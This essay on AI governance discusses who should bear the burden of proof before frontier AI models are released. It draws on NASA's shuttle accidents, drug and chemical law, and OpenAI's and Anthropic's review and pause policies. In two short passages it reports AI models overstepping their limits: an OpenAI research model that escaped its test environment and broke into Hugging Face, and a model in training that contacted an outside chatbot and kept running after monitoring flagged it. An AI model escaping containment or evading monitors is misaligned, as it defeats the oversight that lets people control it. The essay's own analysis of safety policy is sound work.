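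NASA reorganised its safety offices after the Challenger accident, but the burden of proof later shifted back to engineers who raised concerns. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. Columbia broke up on its return, killing another seven astronauts. Investigators found that the engineers had been required to prove that the situation was unsafe.

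### What the burden of proof does

The burden of proof and the standard of proof together amount to a release threshold. The burden determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard is how strong the evidence has to be.

Suppose "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95% certain, although courts avoid giving a number. If opponents of a release have to prove to this standard that a system is unsafe, the company can release it as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below 95%. If the company has to prove to the same standard that the system is safe, that chance must be below 5%. Under the usual standard in civil cases, "more likely than not", it hardly matters who has the burden of proof, because the threshold is 50% either way.

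The standard should depend on the alternative to release, just as the threshold does. In the example, a 2.9% risk is enough to justify a six-month hold, but a permanent ban requires a 37.5% risk. A rule with one standard for both will be too lenient when the alternative is a hold or too strict when it is a ban.

### What a written rule has to settle

A company under pressure to release can talk itself into a lower standard, as Thiokol's managers did overnight. Writing the rule beforehand makes that harder, provided the rule settles these points:

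- who has to prove what, and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive;
- the threshold, as a probability or an amount of expected harm;
- which evidence counts, including failed tests and earlier attempts;
- who can stop a release, and who can overrule them;
- what happens if the deadline passes without an answer;
- what ends a hold.

Under a rule for the example company, the release team would have to show that the risk is below 2.9% and hand over every test result. The head of safety, acting alone, could order a six-month hold, but only the whole board could refuse release permanently.

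The deadline is the hardest part of the rule to write. Automatic release after a missed deadline, as under the 1938 drug law, can reward a developer for handing over its data late, while an automatic hold gives the reviewers no reason to finish. Suppose the company's six-month review ends without an answer and the risk is still 5%. The six months already lost don't affect the next decision, so a second hold must meet the same condition as the first, that the reviewers are more than 57% likely to finish. The reviewers may find that hard to claim after missing one deadline, and someone else should make the estimate.

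### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced models before continuing to train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally, the documents would form a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, but it reverses the burden of proof that NASA set when it asked Thiokol to show that launching was unsafe.

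OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends this approach to a model's whole life, from research to staff use to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to a Japanese account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The review before staff use is valuable because a model can do serious harm before any customer has it. For example, the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was an OpenAI research model that had escaped its test environment.

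The threshold is much less clear. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with dangerous abilities until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. One reviewer might take that to mean a 3% chance of serious harm and another 0.3%, and in the example they would make opposite decisions.

The framework does specify who can stop a release. An advisory group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisers therefore can't stop a release on their own. Thiokol's engineers were in the same position, although no board committee was overseeing their managers that night.

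OpenAI has been most exact about how to stop a model that is already running. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also halts output if it fails. But the 35 seconds start only once somebody decides to intervene. On 20 September, before the company published these details, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

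### Anthropic's pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a stricter rule from 2023, a commitment to pause that applied whatever its rivals did. Under the new policy, *TIME* reported, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Taking rivals into account is reasonable, but outsiders could check the old condition more easily than the new ones, which depend on the leaders' opinion of their own company and its competitors.

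Nine months later, Anthropic paused general releases anyway. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's classifiers for catching misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Separately, it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

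| Step on hold | What ends the hold | If that takes longer than expected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: moving a model to the next stage | A safety review | The model stays at its present stage |
| Anthropic: general release of new models | Better misuse classifiers | The pause continues |
| Anthropic: training the next model | Better security and alignment, in January at the earliest | The company extends the delay |
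| Anthropic: using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days passing | The wait ends anyway |

The training delay has the best terms of Anthropic's three measures, because it has a review date and continues if the work isn't finished. The release pause sensibly lasts until the company's classifiers are good enough, but the company alone decides when they are. The 14-day wait gives people time to test a model, but it ends on a set date whether or not they have learned anything. A rule could also require the tests to produce a result.

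Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much these measures would slow AI down. The estimates are medians of wide ranges. The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait while AI took over more and more AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes for a law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

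Amodei's stated aim for the training delay was to improve security and alignment before the next model existed, and the company gets the full six weeks for that work. The delay slows AI down very little, by an estimated two to three days. If the benefits of AI also arrive only a few days later, society loses very little, and the delay is worthwhile even if the extra safety work is only slightly useful.

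The delay could hurt Anthropic itself much more, since Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company reveals little about why investors bought, but it doesn't support the claim that shareholders make such delays impossible.

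Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. One reader of a forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), suggested that the company might have recently finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a staff member would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, which is some evidence that it did give something up. Anthropic could settle the question by letting an outside evaluator see its training schedule from before the decision.

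### Who checks the company's evidence

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

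Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. A model's limited ability is a good reason to release it, but provides no assurance that a more capable successor is safe. A release rule should therefore specify when both approvals and holds expire.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Unpublished examples in the report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR got much more of the company's private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

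Anthropic can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, and to the review process. A company should revise a bad threshold, but a threshold offers little protection if the company can change it when a model is close to the limit. It would be safer to apply each change only to models that the company hasn't started training, unless the change makes the rule stricter.

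Anthropic and OpenAI now both let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other groups, and its protocol covers disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Evaluators can't stop a release unless the rule gives them that power, and the company that invited them can usually send them away.

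### What the law could require

Laws differ most in what happens if the authorities do nothing. American chemical law changed in much the same way as drug law. Under a 1976 act, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency acted. Since 2016, the agency has had to reach a finding about the chemical's safety before production can start.

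Anthropic's draft AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would have put the burden of proof on the government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, a rival bill, and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it overrode so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

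| Rule | Who has to act or prove something | If the authorities do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | The FDA must object within the deadline | The drug goes on sale |
| US drug law since 1962 | The company must prove that the drug is safe and works | The drug stays off the market |
| US chemical law, 1976 | The agency must act within 90 days | Production can start |
| US chemical law since 2016 | The agency must reach a finding on safety | Production can't start |
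| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The government must convince a court | The release goes ahead |

If a court read the draft's standard as requiring that a catastrophe be more likely than not, the government couldn't have held the company's system, with its 5% risk, for even six months. It also couldn't have stopped a system with a 40% risk, which in the example is too dangerous ever to release. That threshold is far too high, though the best defence of it is that regulators are biased towards delay, so courts should restrain them. With the figures at the start of this section, the regulator's threshold would be too low, since it would hold anything above 0.3%.

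Amodei's position had changed by the end of November. In the passages that Lifland quotes, he wants the government to be able to block releases, and even training and internal use, when a model poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". An administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions, and government agencies or organisations they license would have to test the most advanced models. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. All of these proposals are stricter than the October draft, but they are still in an essay rather than a bill, and "unacceptable" doesn't specify the threshold or who has to prove that a model has crossed it.

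Lifland supports the power to block models but expects officials and companies to fight over every use of it, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such disputes. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. But such a limit slows safe projects as well as unsafe ones, so more is lost to delay.

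Some rules are already binding. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Developers can change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore helps hold a company to its rule but lets the company decide how strict the rule is. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed a California bill on independent safety assessments.

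Courts use a procedure that would suit release decisions better than a single burden of proof. In an emergency, an American federal judge can order someone to stop an activity before hearing their side, but the order normally expires within 14 days, and a longer one requires a hearing and stronger evidence. A regulator could likewise order a short hold on modest evidence of danger, but would need stronger evidence for each extension and the strongest for a permanent ban.
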